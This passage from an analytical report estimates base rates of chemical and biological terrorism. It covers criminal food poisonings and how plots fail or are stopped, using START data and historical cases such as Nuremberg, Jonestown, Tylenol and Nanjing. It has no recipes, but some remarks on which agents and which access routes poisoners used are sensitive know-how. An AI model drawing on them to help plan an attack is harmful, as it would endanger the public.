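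The Islamic State is a tougher test of the idea, because it had working chemical weapons, people who could make them and followers in many countries. Binder and his colleagues surveyed 77 international incidents linked to the group up to January 2017 and found no confirmed use of a chemical bomb. The one clear attempt to pass on the expertise, a plot in Sydney later in 2017, never came close to producing a working device.

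The number of wars does not seem to predict chemical attacks either. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since 1946, yet START has not recorded more than ten CBRN events in any year since 2017. Their argument about AI could still be right, since the Islamic State's campaign ended before capable chatbots existed and so is not evidence for or against it. There is little support so far for the claim that war alone spreads these weapons to terrorists elsewhere.

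### Peacetime cities

Most insurgent attacks do not belong in a reference class for terrorism in a city at peace. Without them, START's data contain at most 162 attacks in 35 years, which lowers the worldwide rate from 8.1 a year to at most 4.6. Even that may be too high for a typical year, because nearly a third of the 162 were in Japan and China, and a single group in each country was responsible for most of that country's attacks.

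The attack at Kiran and the Islamic State's shelling are easy to exclude because both depended on a front line. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's bombs are a harder case because they hit markets and homes, as terrorist attacks often do. But the group also had a wartime supply of explosives and suicide bombers, in a province that the government barely controlled. Its campaign is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk in a city where the state is losing control, but a poor guide to the risk in cities like Paris or Osaka.

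Analysts who exclude these attacks from the frequency estimate should also exclude their low casualties from the estimate of harm. The effects of mustard shells on soldiers in open country are weak evidence of what a chemical would do in a crowded train, and the Tokyo subway attack is a better guide.

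## Mass poisonings and product tampering

People also poison strangers for reasons unrelated to terrorism. In September 2002, the owner of a snack shop near Nanjing, in eastern China, poisoned a competitor's food and killed about 40 people, roughly three times as many as died in the Tokyo subway attack. START's count of ideological attacks excludes his crime because his motive was commercial. It also excludes most product tampering, the deliberate contamination of food, drink, medicine or other goods that strangers will use.

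### START's database of crimes

START's separate database of criminal cases, which Binder calls a prototype, is a first attempt to fill this gap. Of its 71 events, 44 took place in the United States, and 48 were attacks in which someone used an agent or tried to. Those 48 attacks killed 64 people and injured at least 3,180, an average of 1.3 deaths and at least 66 injuries per attack, compared with 1.9 and 21 for ideological attacks.

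One case may account for most of those injuries. *Contextual Factors Among Indiscriminate or Large Attacks on Food or Water Supplies* (Brainard and Hunter, 2016) lists a poisoning that made 2,843 people in Japan ill, which investigators blamed on a disgruntled factory employee. It gives China as the source of the food, but the number matches press reports about a frozen-food factory in Japan, where a contract worker contaminated products in late 2013. If START counts that case the same way, the other 47 attacks injured about 340 people, an average of about 7 each. Many of the 2,843 probably came forward after hearing about the recall, so some may have been ill for other reasons.

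Individuals acting alone committed 87 percent of the criminal events. Many of them poisoned members of the public to hurt an employer or a business rival, which tends to harm far more people than targeting one person. Binder adds that some attackers who caused many casualties did not intend to, and either did not know or did not care how many people they would hurt.

### Twelve lone killers

START's database of individual perpetrators, which goes back to 1932, includes twelve people who acted alone and killed at least five people each. They killed 203 people, an average of 17 each, which is about twice the average for a fatal ideological attack. All twelve had criminal motives. Only one is known to have had an advanced education, and Binder thinks the others probably had none.

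The exception may be Bruce Ivins, who had a doctorate and whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters that killed five people. This is a guess, because Binder does not name the twelve. If it is right, START treats the letters as a crime rather than as terrorism.

The database lists another 48 lone actors whose motives were ideological or unknown, and none of them killed five or more people. Twelve of the 136 lone criminals did, or 9 percent. At that rate, we would expect about four such killers among the other 48, and the chance of finding none would be around 1 percent. But START's researchers were more likely to hear of a private poisoner if he killed many people, and police stop many ideological plotters before they act. The comparison therefore doesn't show that criminals are more capable, though the cases do show that someone without advanced education can kill a dozen people with poison.

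The database leaves out anyone whom the police never identified, including whoever poisoned Tylenol capsules in Chicago in 1982.

### Nuremberg, 1946

In April 1946 a group of Holocaust survivors called Nakam (Hebrew for "vengeance") poisoned bread meant for former SS men in an American prison camp near Nuremberg. *Poisoning Mystery*, a news report from that month in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, lists 2,283 prisoners as ill, more than 200 of them in hospital, and no deaths. *Jewish avenger's sole regret*, an Associated Press article in The Times of Israel that draws on declassified US Army files, also reports no known deaths.

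Nakam wanted to kill 12,000 men, and some of its members took jobs at the bakery that supplied the camp. Army investigators thought the group had enough arsenic, in theory, to kill several times that number. Nobody knows for certain why no one died. In 2016 a local German newspaper suggested that thousands might have died after all, but historians dismissed this as far-fetched speculation (Balandat 2016, *Enthüllung oder Verschwörungstheorie?*).

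The attack would probably meet Carus's definition of terrorism, since the group was avenging a people rather than pursuing a personal grievance. It is missing from the terrorism databases mainly because it predates their records.

### Jonestown, 1978

On 18 November 1978, 907 members of the Peoples Temple, an American cult led by Jim Jones, died of cyanide poisoning at their settlement in Guyana. San Diego State University's *How many people died on November 18?* gives this figure and counts another 11 people who died in Guyana that day by gun or knife.

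San Diego State University's *Murder vs. Suicide* says most researchers accept that the children who died at Jonestown were murdered, though the deaths are often called a mass suicide. It argues that the elderly were murdered too, since many depended on others for help. The dead included 279 people aged 17 or younger and at least 162 aged 65 or older, together nearly half of those who died of poison. It is still unclear whether the other adults were murdered or killed themselves. San Diego State University's *What exactly happened on 18 November 1978?* lists several possibilities, including that Jones's followers forced people to drink at gunpoint.

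At least 279 of the 907 deaths at Jonestown can sensibly be counted as murders by poison, but a forecast of attacks on strangers should leave out all 907 because the cult was killing its own members.

### Tylenol, Wakayama and Nanjing

Seven people in the Chicago area died in 1982 after taking capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, that someone had laced with cyanide. Prosecutors never charged anyone with the murders, but a man went to prison for trying to extort $1 million from the manufacturer. Within weeks of the deaths, the US Food and Drug Administration required tamper-resistant packaging for most non-prescription medicines. Congress made tampering a federal crime in 1983.

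Tampering continued after the new rules. In 1986 cyanide in Tylenol killed a woman in New York State, and a woman in Washington State killed her husband and a stranger by putting cyanide in another painkiller. But no later case of medicine tampering in the United States seems to have killed as many people as the seven who died in 1982. The packaging may be part of the reason, though such killings were so rare before 1982 that we can't tell how many the rules prevented.

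In July 1998 somebody put arsenic in a pot of curry at a neighbourhood festival in Wakayama, Japan. Sixty-seven people fell ill and four of them died. A court sentenced a local woman, Masumi Hayashi, to death in 2002, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2009. She says she is innocent, and the courts never established a motive.

Early reports put the death toll in the Nanjing case at 38, and Chinese authorities later put it at 42, with about 300 people ill. Brainard and Hunter attribute 49 deaths worldwide to business rivalry, so most of those deaths came from this one crime. They also cite *Tetramine poisoning in China*, which argues that limits on the sale of rat poison have since reduced the number of attacks.

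### How often people poison food

Gregory Dalziel, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compiled a chronology of malicious food contamination from 1950 to 2008. RSIS's *Food Terrorism* (2009) gives its totals as 365 incidents, 391 deaths and 4,355 injuries, or about six incidents a year, with an average of one death and 12 injuries each. Most were household murders, so the totals mostly reflect domestic homicide rather than attacks on the public. Incidents in restaurants averaged 40 casualties.

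Terrorist groups were responsible for only four of the 365 incidents. The last of these was in 1992, when a cell of the Kurdistan Workers' Party tried and failed to poison a water tank at a Turkish airbase. *Updates to Dalziel's Food Defence (Defense) Events* (Lieb, 2022) extends the list to 2022 but classes needles in bags of green beans as a biological agent, so the later entries need checking before use.

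Brainard and Hunter's survey covers 1946 to mid-2015 and includes only attacks that were indiscriminate or had more than four victims, so it leaves out small household poisonings. They found 224 attacks or threats against food. In 140 of these, somebody ate or drank the poison.

Their total of 1,171 deaths is probably too high, because it includes 381 deaths from before 1949, most of which seem to come from Nuremberg. Their table lists 309 deaths from arsenic but only 842 survivors, far fewer than the 2,283 prisoners who fell ill at Nuremberg. They appear to have relied on an account in which hundreds of prisoners died. From 1949 onwards, they count 790 deaths. Cults that killed their own members account for at least 509 of these, which leaves at most 281, or about four a year.

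The study also found 84 attacks or threats against water supplies, but the evidence for these is weaker. Only 8 percent of the water cases were rated "highly credible", compared with 31 percent of the food cases. Somebody drank the water in 35 of the 84 cases, and 7 cases were fatal. Most of the deaths come from the alleged poisoning of more than 200 people by the Rhodesian government between 1978 and 1980, which doesn't belong in a base rate for non-state actors.

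The survey also includes 60 food cases that were threats nobody carried out. Only about 8 of the 140 actual poisonings followed a warning, so about one threat in eight led to a poisoning. The true share is probably lower, because companies keep many threats out of the news. Extortionists were behind 49 of the food cases but killed only one person.

### Illness in Afghan and Iranian schools

Some reported mass poisonings may not have been poisonings. From about 2009, groups of Afghan pupils, mostly girls, fell ill at school with headaches, dizziness and nausea, and many people blamed the Taliban. Afghan health officials said in 2010 that blood tests from several incidents showed organophosphates. But the World Health Organization found no poison when it investigated, and in 2012 it named the most likely cause as mass psychogenic illness, in which real symptoms spread through a group under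 stress without any toxic exposure. More than 1,600 people had needed treatment, and none had died.

A larger wave of suspected poisonings began in Iran in November 2022. UN experts reported that more than 1,200 girls at 91 schools had been affected, while a member of Iran's parliament said 5,000 pupils at about 230 schools had fallen ill. Officials at first suggested that somebody wanted to close girls' schools, and the police announced more than 100 arrests. In April 2023 the intelligence ministry said it had found no toxic substance and blamed stink bombs, mischief and anxiety.

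The Iranian government had a strong interest in that conclusion, since schoolgirls had joined months of anti-government protests, and it did not let independent investigators check. But most of the girls recovered quickly, and the illness spread as news of it spread, which fits a psychogenic outbreak better than thousands of poisonings. A few real releases of an irritant could also have frightened pupils at other schools into feeling ill.

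These cases are best left out of the base rate until there is better evidence. Adding the higher Iranian figure and the Afghan cases would more than double START's 5,845 injuries but add no confirmed deaths. Some of the Afghan school cases may already be in the databases. START records nine attacks in Afghanistan in 2010, when several girls' schools there reported gas attacks. If some of the nine are school cases, START's count of ideological attacks includes events that may never have been attacks.

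### Why these cases are easy to miss

| Case | Deaths | Survivors who fell ill | Motive | Why START's ideological database omits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg, 1946 | None known | 2,283 | Revenge for the Holocaust | Before 1990 |
| Jonestown, 1978 | 907 by poison | No reliable count | A cult leader's orders | Before 1990 |
| Tylenol, 1982 | 7 | None reported | Unknown | Before 1990, no known ideology |
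| Wakayama, 1998 | 4 | 63 | Not established | No known ideology |
| Nanjing, 2002 | 38 to 42 | About 300 | Business rivalry | Crime |

The lack of an ideology is part of the explanation, but different authorities also deal with different kinds of poisoning. In the United States, product tampering is a separate federal offence, food regulators deal with contamination, local police treat the rest as murder or assault, and nobody has to combine their records.

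Many cases also get little coverage outside the country where they happened. China had 44 of the 224 food cases, second only to the United States and Canada combined, yet Brainard and Hunter searched only in English. For 103 incidents they had a single report, often in translation. They found a confession, indictment or conviction in only about a third of all cases. Where they had several reports, these often disagreed about whether the cause was a deliberate attack or negligence, so some real attacks have probably been recorded as accidents.

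The GTD is also inconsistent about cult killings. Its deadliest chemical entry appears to be the Ugandan killings, but it has no entry as large as Jonestown.

### The base rate with crimes included

START's data show an average of about 8 ideological attacks and 16 deaths a year. The criminal database adds at most 5 attacks and 6 deaths a year for 2014 to 2023. Brainard and Hunter's longer survey suggests about 4 deaths a year from food attacks, excluding cults and the years before 1949.

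| Measure | Terrorism databases | With crimes and cult killings added |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 8 | About 13 |
| Deaths a year, without Jonestown | 16 | 20 to 22 |
| Attacks with 100 or more killed or injured, 1970 to 2021 | At least 7 | At least 10 |
| Attacks with 100 or more deaths, 1970 to 2021 | 1 | 2 |

The first two rows combine averages from different periods, so they are rough. They are probably also too low, because the criminal database is a prototype that mostly covers the United States. Chemical and biological attacks are therefore at least 50% more common than in START's count of ideological attacks, and deaths are at least 25% higher.

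Adding Jonestown, Nanjing and the Japanese frozen-food case raises the GTD's minimum count of mass-casualty attacks from seven, which includes Oregon, to ten, or from one about every seven years to one about every five. The frozen-food case is the least certain of the three because it relies on self-reported illness.

The extra cases change the estimate much less for attacks that kill at least 100 people. In both such cases in the table, a cult killed its own followers. None of the poisonings of strangers described here killed as many as 100 people.

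### Skill, access and intent

Most of these poisoners needed very little skill. They used what was at hand, such as rat poison or a product from work, and Brainard and Hunter find that their choice of poison depended mostly on availability.

Access to the victims' food mattered more. In 56 percent of the attacks in which somebody consumed the poison, the food came from volunteers, fellow believers, relatives or caterers, and these attacks caused nearly nine tenths of the deaths. Attackers rarely got poison to consumers through factories and shops, which were the target in 73 percent of the threats and plots in which nobody consumed poison. Security at those companies may be one reason, but many of these cases were extortion attempts by people who never meant to poison anyone.

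Millions of people prepare food for others and could buy a poison, yet the two food inventories record only a few attacks a year. Some attacks are surely missing, but one that killed many people would be hard to overlook. The main limit on crude poisoning therefore seems to be that very few people want to do it. In 2004 Tommy Thompson, the outgoing US health secretary, said he could not understand why terrorists had not attacked the food supply, since it was so easy. Dalziel replies that officials who think this way consider only how vulnerable food is, and should also ask who intends to attack it and who is able to.

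Officials often support the warning with accidents, such as the industrial rapeseed oil that merchants in Spain illegally sold for cooking in 1981. RSIS says the oil killed 800 people, about twice as many as all 365 incidents in Dalziel's chronology combined. The case shows how far a contaminated product can travel through ordinary trade, but not that an attacker could do the same on purpose.

Starting an epidemic is harder than poisoning food. A poisoner would have to obtain a pathogen that spreads from person to person, rather than a chemical, and keep it alive and infectious. None of the twelve lone killers, nor anyone else in this part of the record, is known to have done anything like this.

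The few people who put infectious agents in food also had quite different backgrounds from the typical poisoner. Only nine of Dalziel's 365 incidents involved biological material, and according to RSIS (2008), disgruntled and highly trained medical professionals carried out most attacks of this kind. In one of the worst, which RSIS dates to 1964, a Japanese doctor named Mitsuru Suzuki killed four people and made 200 colleagues ill with typhoid bacteria. These figures are uncertain, and a trial court acquitted Suzuki before a higher court found him guilty. If the figures are right, this was a mass-casualty biological attack, like the one in Oregon. Typhoid can pass from person to person, but the outbreak did not become an epidemic.

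Brainard and Hunter's table lists 912 people ill and no deaths from microbes in food, but they write in the text that biological agents killed about as many people as arsenic or tetramine did. The table is more believable, because it attributes 309 deaths to arsenic and 59 to tetramine, and one death toll could hardly be close to both. More than 80 percent of the 912 fell ill in Oregon.

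## Where plots fail between first interest and casualties

To hurt anyone with a chemical or biological attack, a person has to want to carry it out, obtain an agent, turn it into something usable and deliver it. Most known plots stop before an attempt. START's totals show how many recorded events ended in an attempt, an injury or a death, but they show much less about the earlier steps.

### From 593 events to 65 with deaths

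The counts in this table come from Binder.

| Stage | Events | Share of the previous row | Share of all events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded plot or attack | 593 | | 100% |
| Use of an agent, or an attempt to use one | 284 | 48% | 48% |
| At least one apparent injury from the agent | 159 | 56% | 27% |
| At least one confirmed death from the agent | 65 | 41% | 11% |

About half of the recorded events stopped before an attempt. Another fifth reached an attempt but caused no known injury. The share of attacks with injuries that also killed someone is approximate, because an attack that killed everyone it hurt might appear among the 65 fatal attacks but not among the 159 with injuries. Binder's figures can also be read as giving 89 fatal attacks, in which case 56 percent of the attacks that injured someone also killed someone, and 15 percent of all events ended in a death.

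The 309 events that never reached an attempt involve plotters at very different stages. START's coders record whether a plotter had acquired an agent or built a weapon, but Binder gives no totals for those steps, so his summary can't show whether plotters more often fail to get an agent or fail to make it usable. Someone with the full data could count each kind of failure.

The count in the first row of the table is also far too low, because a person who thinks about poison for a month and loses interest doesn't appear in the news. If START had missed 1,000 such plots, a number invented for illustration, the share of plots that reach an attempt would fall from 48 to 18 percent, and the share that kill someone would fall from 11 to 4 percent.

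Those missing plots would not affect the share of attempts that cause injury, so that share is more reliable. It has a smaller problem, which is that harmless attempts can also go unnoticed, as Aum Shinrikyo's biological releases did for years. If START has missed 100 harmless attempts, the share that cause injury is 41 percent rather than 56 percent.

### What counts as success

Researchers use "success" in at least three ways, and the same attack can succeed in one sense and fail in another.

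Binder's table of ideologies uses the loosest test, which is whether a plot reached an attempt. Even Aum's first botulinum releases would pass it. In the GTD, an attack is successful if it had a tangible effect, whether or not it achieved the attacker's larger goals, so a bomb that explodes is a success even if the building stays up. The 77.84 percent success rate that Castro-Delgado and colleagues give for chemical incidents therefore includes some incidents that only damaged property.

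Attackers care whether they achieved the harm they intended, but no database measures this well. The poisonings in Oregon and Nuremberg made thousands of people ill, but the attackers did not achieve their aims. The cult in Oregon did not win its election, and Nakam had wanted to kill its victims in Nuremberg. By contrast, an insurgent who uses a chemical shell can achieve his aim without injuring any soldiers.

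To measure success in this sense, a database would need to record each attacker's aim, which is often unknown. Some attackers die or are never identified, and those who stand trial have good reason to play down their plans. Counting attacks that killed as many people as the attacker said he intended would be a rough substitute, but few attackers announce a number.

Castro-Delgado and colleagues suggest that a high success rate alongside a falling number of incidents may mean terrorists have become more efficient and need fewer attempts. Their data can't support this because the GTD leaves out abandoned plots, so the success rate would be the same whether attackers had abandoned two plots for each attack or twenty.

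### Why some movements seem to carry out every plot

The share of events that became attacks varies widely between ideologies. The last column below shows how many people START's database of individual perpetrators lists under each ideology.

| Ideology | Events | Attacks | Share that became attacks | Identified people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 100% | 2 |
| Animal rights | 11 | 8 | 73% | 2 |
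| Left-wing | 41 | 28 | 68% | 23 |
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 61% | 46 |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 | 44% | 18 |
| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 35% | 168 |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 | 9% | 56 |

Binder does not explain the 100 percent for anti-abortion extremists, but the last column suggests that their unfinished plots may have gone unnoticed. START names only two people for 22 attacks, so researchers probably learned of most of the attacks from the clinics rather than from arrests. Many of the attacks probably used butyric acid, a foul-smelling chemical that extremists put into dozens of North American clinics in the 1990s. Such an attack takes little preparation, so police have little time to discover it.

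Right-wing extremists, by contrast, account for 56 identified people and only two attacks, so most of their events must have become public through an arrest. The same explanation fits the 60 events with no known ideology. Of these, 45 were attacks, presumably because police who foil a plot usually have a suspect whose beliefs they can describe, which they lack when an attack is unsolved.

The pattern is only approximate. Few ethnonationalist perpetrators have been identified, but ethnonationalists account for a middling share of attacks, and the perpetrator database covers a longer period than the event data. Still, the pattern is a better explanation than differences in skill, since nothing suggests that anti-abortion extremists are more skilled in chemistry than Islamists.

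The share of criminal cases that are attacks depends heavily on how researchers find the cases. In START's prototype database of crimes, 48 of 71 events (68 percent) were attacks. START's ideological database includes another 43 events that START suspects were criminal, and 28 percent of those were attacks. The shares differ by 40 percentage points even though the same researchers coded both sets under nearly the same scheme.

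### Plotters who change their minds

According to Binder, plotters abandoned at least 32 of the 593 recorded events and are confirmed to have moved on to a conventional plot in 12 of those cases (37.5 percent). That share is probably a minimum, because some later plots may never have come to light. In Britain, for example, a couple who had planned a ricin attack in 2016 turned to homemade explosives.

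In 2017, the Islamic State directed a cell in Sydney from Syria. Binder reports that the cell began planning a chemical attack, dropped it, and tried to put a hidden bomb on an airliner. When that failed, its controller in Syria moved it back to chemicals, this time a toxic gas. Australian police, who had learned of the cell from a foreign intelligence service, arrested the plotters before they could carry out the gas attack. Courts later convicted two brothers.

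The bomb reached Sydney airport and came much closer to killing people than either chemical plan did. The case also doesn't fit any single label, because the cell abandoned one chemical plot and police stopped the next. An analyst who counted only the final outcome would credit the police and miss the earlier abandonment.

A plot that turns into a bombing counts as a failed plot in a forecast of chemical attacks. The bombing might still have been worse for the people on the aircraft than the original plan, since conventional weapons work more reliably, which is why groups mostly prefer them. Binder notes that a government might even decide not to push plotters away from poisons if the chemical plot is more likely to fail or easier to catch than the bombing that would replace it. He does not say that any government has done this.

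### Three alleged plots from 2025 and 2026

Since the end of the period covered by START's data, prosecutors in India, Britain and Canada have brought charges in three cases over alleged plots involving ricin or chemicals. No court has yet convicted anyone in these cases.

India's National Investigation Agency (NIA), the federal counter-terrorism police, charged three men in May 2026 with plotting a mass poisoning for the Islamic State, according to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026). Gujarat state's anti-terrorist police had stopped the main accused, a Hyderabad doctor named Syed Ahmed Mohiuddin, at a toll plaza in November 2025, and say they found illegal weapons and four litres of castor oil in his car. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* quotes the agency's statement that he had turned his home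 into a secret laboratory for making ricin. The alleged laboratory matters more than the castor oil, which is weak evidence by itself because it is an ordinary household product.

The NIA's public summary does not explain why police stopped that car. IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* describes a period of investigation before the arrests, so the stop was probably not a routine traffic check. The same article notes that the summary leaves open whether preparations reached an operational stage. According to Hindustan Times' *Bioterror conspiracy case*, investigators were still examining digital evidence and seized materials when the NIA filed the charges.

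In the British case, police arrested two Iranian men, Salam Ahmadyan and Rahman Salehi, in Manchester on 20 September 2026. Prosecutors say the men scouted a synagogue and a Jewish museum for a chlorine bomb attack, at the direction of someone believed to be in Iran (Associated Press, *Iranian men scouted UK synagogue for chlorine bomb plot, prosecutor says*, ABC News, 2026). Police allegedly saw them photographing and filming Jewish sites on the eve of Yom Kippur. Both men intend to plead not guilty, and their trial should start on 15 June 2027 (*Iranian men to go on trial next year over alleged plot*, The Times of Israel, 2026). Prosecutors have not said publicly whether officers were already following the men.

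Even if a jury convicts both men, START might leave the case out of its database. Prosecutors have described the device as a homemade explosive, so chlorine may have been an ingredient of the bomb rather than the means of harming people. START also excludes state-directed operations. The home secretary linked the case to threats from the Iranian government, but prosecutors reportedly said the contact was in Iran without calling him an official.

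Canadian police arrested Louay Angoud, a 24-year-old from Quebec City, on 23 September 2026, after an investigation that began in April (Saint-Arnaud (2026), in *Quebec City man accused of planning a chemical attack*). They allege that he communicated online with members of the Islamic State and gathered information for building a chemical weapon to poison Canadians. Global News' *Quebec man accused of chemical weapon plot faces terrorism charges* lists four charges, including possession of a weapon for a dangerous purpose. CityNews' *Quebec City man intended to build chemical weapon* (2026) notes that the allegations are untested in court. Police have not said what first drew their attention, though a reasonable guess is his online contacts.

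If the allegations are true, the Quebec suspect was still collecting information, the Manchester pair had instructions and had looked at targets, and the Indian doctor had started production. None of them attempted an attack, and START would count each case as one event.

In all three cases, and in Sydney, the suspects allegedly had contacts abroad. Such contacts can supply instructions and money, but intelligence services can intercept their messages. Plotters who tell nobody are harder to find, so they may be missing from the record.

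### Police or incompetence?

Police probably stopped most of the plots in START's data that never reached an attempt. Binder describes these 309 plots as "abandoned or interdicted", meaning that the plotters gave up or the authorities stepped in. Only 32 were definitely abandoned, so police may have stopped up to 277. Plotters may have quietly dropped some of those 277, but they would have to have dropped many of them for police to have stopped fewer than half of the 309.

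However, most plots become public through arrests, so the database over-represents plots that police stopped compared with those that failed quietly. I would guess that far more people who looked into a chemical or biological attack gave up or failed than went to prison, but nobody has the data to check.

The number of foiled plots also depends on how hard police are looking. Binder finds that surges in plots that stopped short of an attack seem to coincide with stronger enforcement. In one surge, from 2015 to 2020, START recorded 36 plots that were abandoned or stopped, as the Islamic State expanded its operations abroad. This surge began and ended a year or two later than the group's chemical attacks did. The delay may have arisen because police looked harder after seeing those attacks, or because the group put more effort into foreign plots as it lost territory.

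An arrest also makes it impossible to know whether the plot would have succeeded. A plotter caught with a recipe might have poisoned a crowd or spent two years failing to make anything, and the database entry would be the same. The best available guide is what happened when attackers did go ahead. If all 277 remaining plots had reached an attempt and injured and killed people as often as the 284 recorded attacks did, they would have added about 155 attacks with injuries and 63 with deaths, roughly doubling both totals.

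I think doubling is too high. Many of those plotters would have given up before an attempt, and the ones police found early were probably less careful than those who went on to attack. The 284 attacks also include many by insurgents, who often had better supplies than a plotter in a flat. A single capable group among the 277 could still have caused enough casualties to offset many failures, so the estimate is more reliable for the number of attacks than for the number of victims.

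Incompetence also makes plotters easier to catch. A plotter who lacks skills, as most of these attackers do, has to ask more people for help, buy more things and take longer, and each of these gives the police another chance to discover the plot. The police mostly left Aum Shinrikyo alone, so it had time to fail repeatedly before it produced sarin.

Once someone attempts an attack, the police affect the outcome less. When an attack killed nobody, the usual reasons were probably a weak agent, poor delivery or an attacker who did not want to kill. Screening stopped some of the others. In 2020 a Canadian woman, Pascale Ferrier, mailed ricin to President Trump, and staff intercepted the letter before it reached the White House.

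Projecting START's attack rate forward therefore assumes that police will keep catching plotters about as often as they have so far. If police caught none, the number of attacks could at most roughly double, counting only the plots they are known to have had a chance to stop. Fear of arrest also deters people from starting a plot, and no database records those people.

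## Whether terrorists want mass killing or publicity

Fear of arrest keeps some people from starting a chemical or biological plot, but others may never consider one because a massacre would not help them. Brian Jenkins, who directed terrorism research at the RAND Corporation, made that argument in 1975, when he famously wrote, "Terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead." If he was right, the base rate is low partly because of what terrorists want, and that would remain true even if the weapons became easy to make.

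### What Jenkins argued

*Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (Jenkins, 1975) is mainly about nuclear weapons and mentions chemical and biological weapons only in passing. Jenkins thought the chief attraction of nuclear weapons was the fear and publicity that the word "nuclear" generates, so a hoax might serve a group well enough. He wrote that the wish for an audience might explain why terrorists had not used chemical and biological weapons, "apart from the technical difficulties involved". People who quote the famous sentence usually leave out that qualification.

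He had the groups of the 1970s in mind. The journalist Judith Miller, in *Catastrophe Update*, lists the IRA in Northern Ireland, ETA in Spain, the Red Brigades in Italy, the Red Army Faction in Germany and a few Palestinian groups, none of which had killed in large numbers. They also had easier ways to get attention. RAND studied 77 international hostage-takings from 1968 to 1975 and found that kidnappers ran little risk of death or capture and would probably win at least some of their demands (Jenkins 1977, *Rand's Research on Terrorism*).

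Jenkins and later writers give four separate reasons for restraint:

- **Publicity.** Terrorists use violence to send a message to the people watching, and a few dramatic deaths can be enough to send it.
- **Supporters.** A massacre could alienate the population a group claims to fight for, and split the group itself.
- **Retaliation.** It could also provoke a crackdown that destroys the group. Lowther argues that an attack with weapons of mass destruction would harden American resolve rather than change American policy.
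- **Reliability.** Guns and bombs work more predictably than chemical and biological agents, which, as Lowther notes, depend heavily on conditions such as the weather.

Jenkins's best evidence was about ordinary weapons. In the speech *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism*, Jenkins (1977) pointed out that terrorists had not yet killed as many people as their existing weapons allowed. The difficulty of making a chemical or biological weapon cannot explain why they had not killed more.

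Jenkins held to this view for at least a decade. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported his opinion that killing large numbers of people with chemical or biological weapons would not serve most terrorist groups. In a poll the same year, most experts predicted chemical terrorism by the end of the century. They were right, since Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Tokyo ten years later, but Aum was an exception to Jenkins's claim, which was only about most groups.

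### The "new terrorism"

Bruce Hoffman, who had worked with Jenkins at RAND, thought religion had changed what terrorists wanted. In *Holy terror*, Hoffman (1995) argued that religious groups were far deadlier than secular ones because they saw violence as a divine duty, felt alienated from society and counted a very broad range of people as enemies. He saw the same traits in American white supremacists and in some radical Jewish and Sikh movements. RAND's figures gave him some support, since Shia groups committed about 8 percent of international terrorist attacks from 1982 to 1989 but caused nearly 30 percent of the deaths.

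The historian Walter Laqueur made a similar argument in *The New Terrorism* (1999), as did Steven Simon and Daniel Benjamin, two former White House counter-terrorism officials, in *The Age of Sacred Terror* (2002). As *Holy Terror and Mass Killings?* (Asal and Blum, 2005) summarises the reasoning, the "new" terrorists believe they are fighting a cosmic battle against evil, so they worry less about keeping a constituency's support and are more willing to kill large numbers of people.

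Jenkins revised his view after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *The New Age of Terrorism*, a 2006 chapter, he wrote that many terrorists now wanted both a large audience and many deaths. He thought the old restraints had weakened because long conflicts had brutalised the groups, their more squeamish members had left, and ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism had replaced political aims. He also thought terrorism had become so common that a group needed to kill more people to make the news.

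His last reason changes the original argument, because it means a group that wants publicity may kill more people to get it. How much the wish for an audience restrains a group depends on how many other attacks are competing for attention.

### What conventional massacres show

Jenkins also wrote in 2006 that the worst attacks had killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands in 2001. A 1978 arson attack in Iran doesn't fit this pattern, since it killed about 400 people. The table gives commonly reported death tolls for some of the deadliest attacks.

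| Attack | Means | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cinema in Abadan, Iran, 1978 | Fire | About 400 |
| Air India Flight 182, 1985 | Bomb in luggage | 329 |
| New York, Washington and Pennsylvania, 2001 | Hijacked airliners | Nearly 3,000 |
| School in Beslan, Russia, 2004 | Guns and bombs | More than 330 |
| Mogadishu, Somalia, 2017 | Truck bomb | Nearly 600 |
| Southern Israel, 2023 | Mostly guns | More than 1,100 |

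These attacks count against the idea that terrorists limit killing because they want publicity, since the attackers either wanted hundreds of deaths or accepted them. But the attacks fit a preference for reliable weapons. Someone who wanted to kill 300 people could do it with fire, a bomb or guns, and had little reason to spend years on a weapon that might not work. The table cannot show how strong that preference was, because some groups may have used bombs only after failing to make other weapons. Al-Qaeda, for example, had tried to develop biological weapons.

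Such massacres are also very rare, with only one attack in 2025 killing more than 100 people. Some of the other attackers surely hoped to kill more, but Jenkins's sentence still describes the usual attack fairly well. Benjamin (2006) had some sympathy for the older view too, writing in *Notes on the Future of Terrorism* that terrorists' tools and the general scale of their violence had long stayed much the same.

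Fear of losing supporters has better evidence behind it. After a Real IRA bomb killed 29 people in Omagh, Northern Ireland, in 1998, public anger was so great that the group declared a ceasefire within weeks. Officials blamed the Somali group al-Shabaab for the Mogadishu bomb, but it never claimed the attack, which killed mostly Somali civilians. Jenkins noted in 2006 that even the most fanatical jihadists argued about whether killing Muslim bystanders was acceptable and whether beheadings did them more harm than good.

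The threat of retaliation did not stop al-Qaeda in 2001, and the American response drove it from its base in Afghanistan. The Islamic State used mustard agent while a coalition was already bombing it, so it had less to lose by doing so. The threat of retaliation probably deters groups that have territory or a sponsor to protect and are not yet fighting for survival.

If terrorists want publicity, we would also expect many people to threaten to use these weapons and few to use them, because a hoax gets most of the attention of an attack with almost no effort. That is roughly what happened in the United States. Tucker reports that about 80 percent of alleged cases of chemical and biological terrorism were hoaxes.

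Publicity does not explain the real biological attacks, however. Most of the attackers kept quiet, and a slow illness that looks natural is a poor way to send a message. Jenkins made a similar point in 1977 about radioactive contamination, arguing that terrorists preferred "immediate dramatic effects" and that its victims might fall ill decades later. This suggests that groups seeking attention will usually avoid pathogens, and that those who choose them are more likely to have another aim, such as keeping voters at home.

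### Which groups seek these weapons

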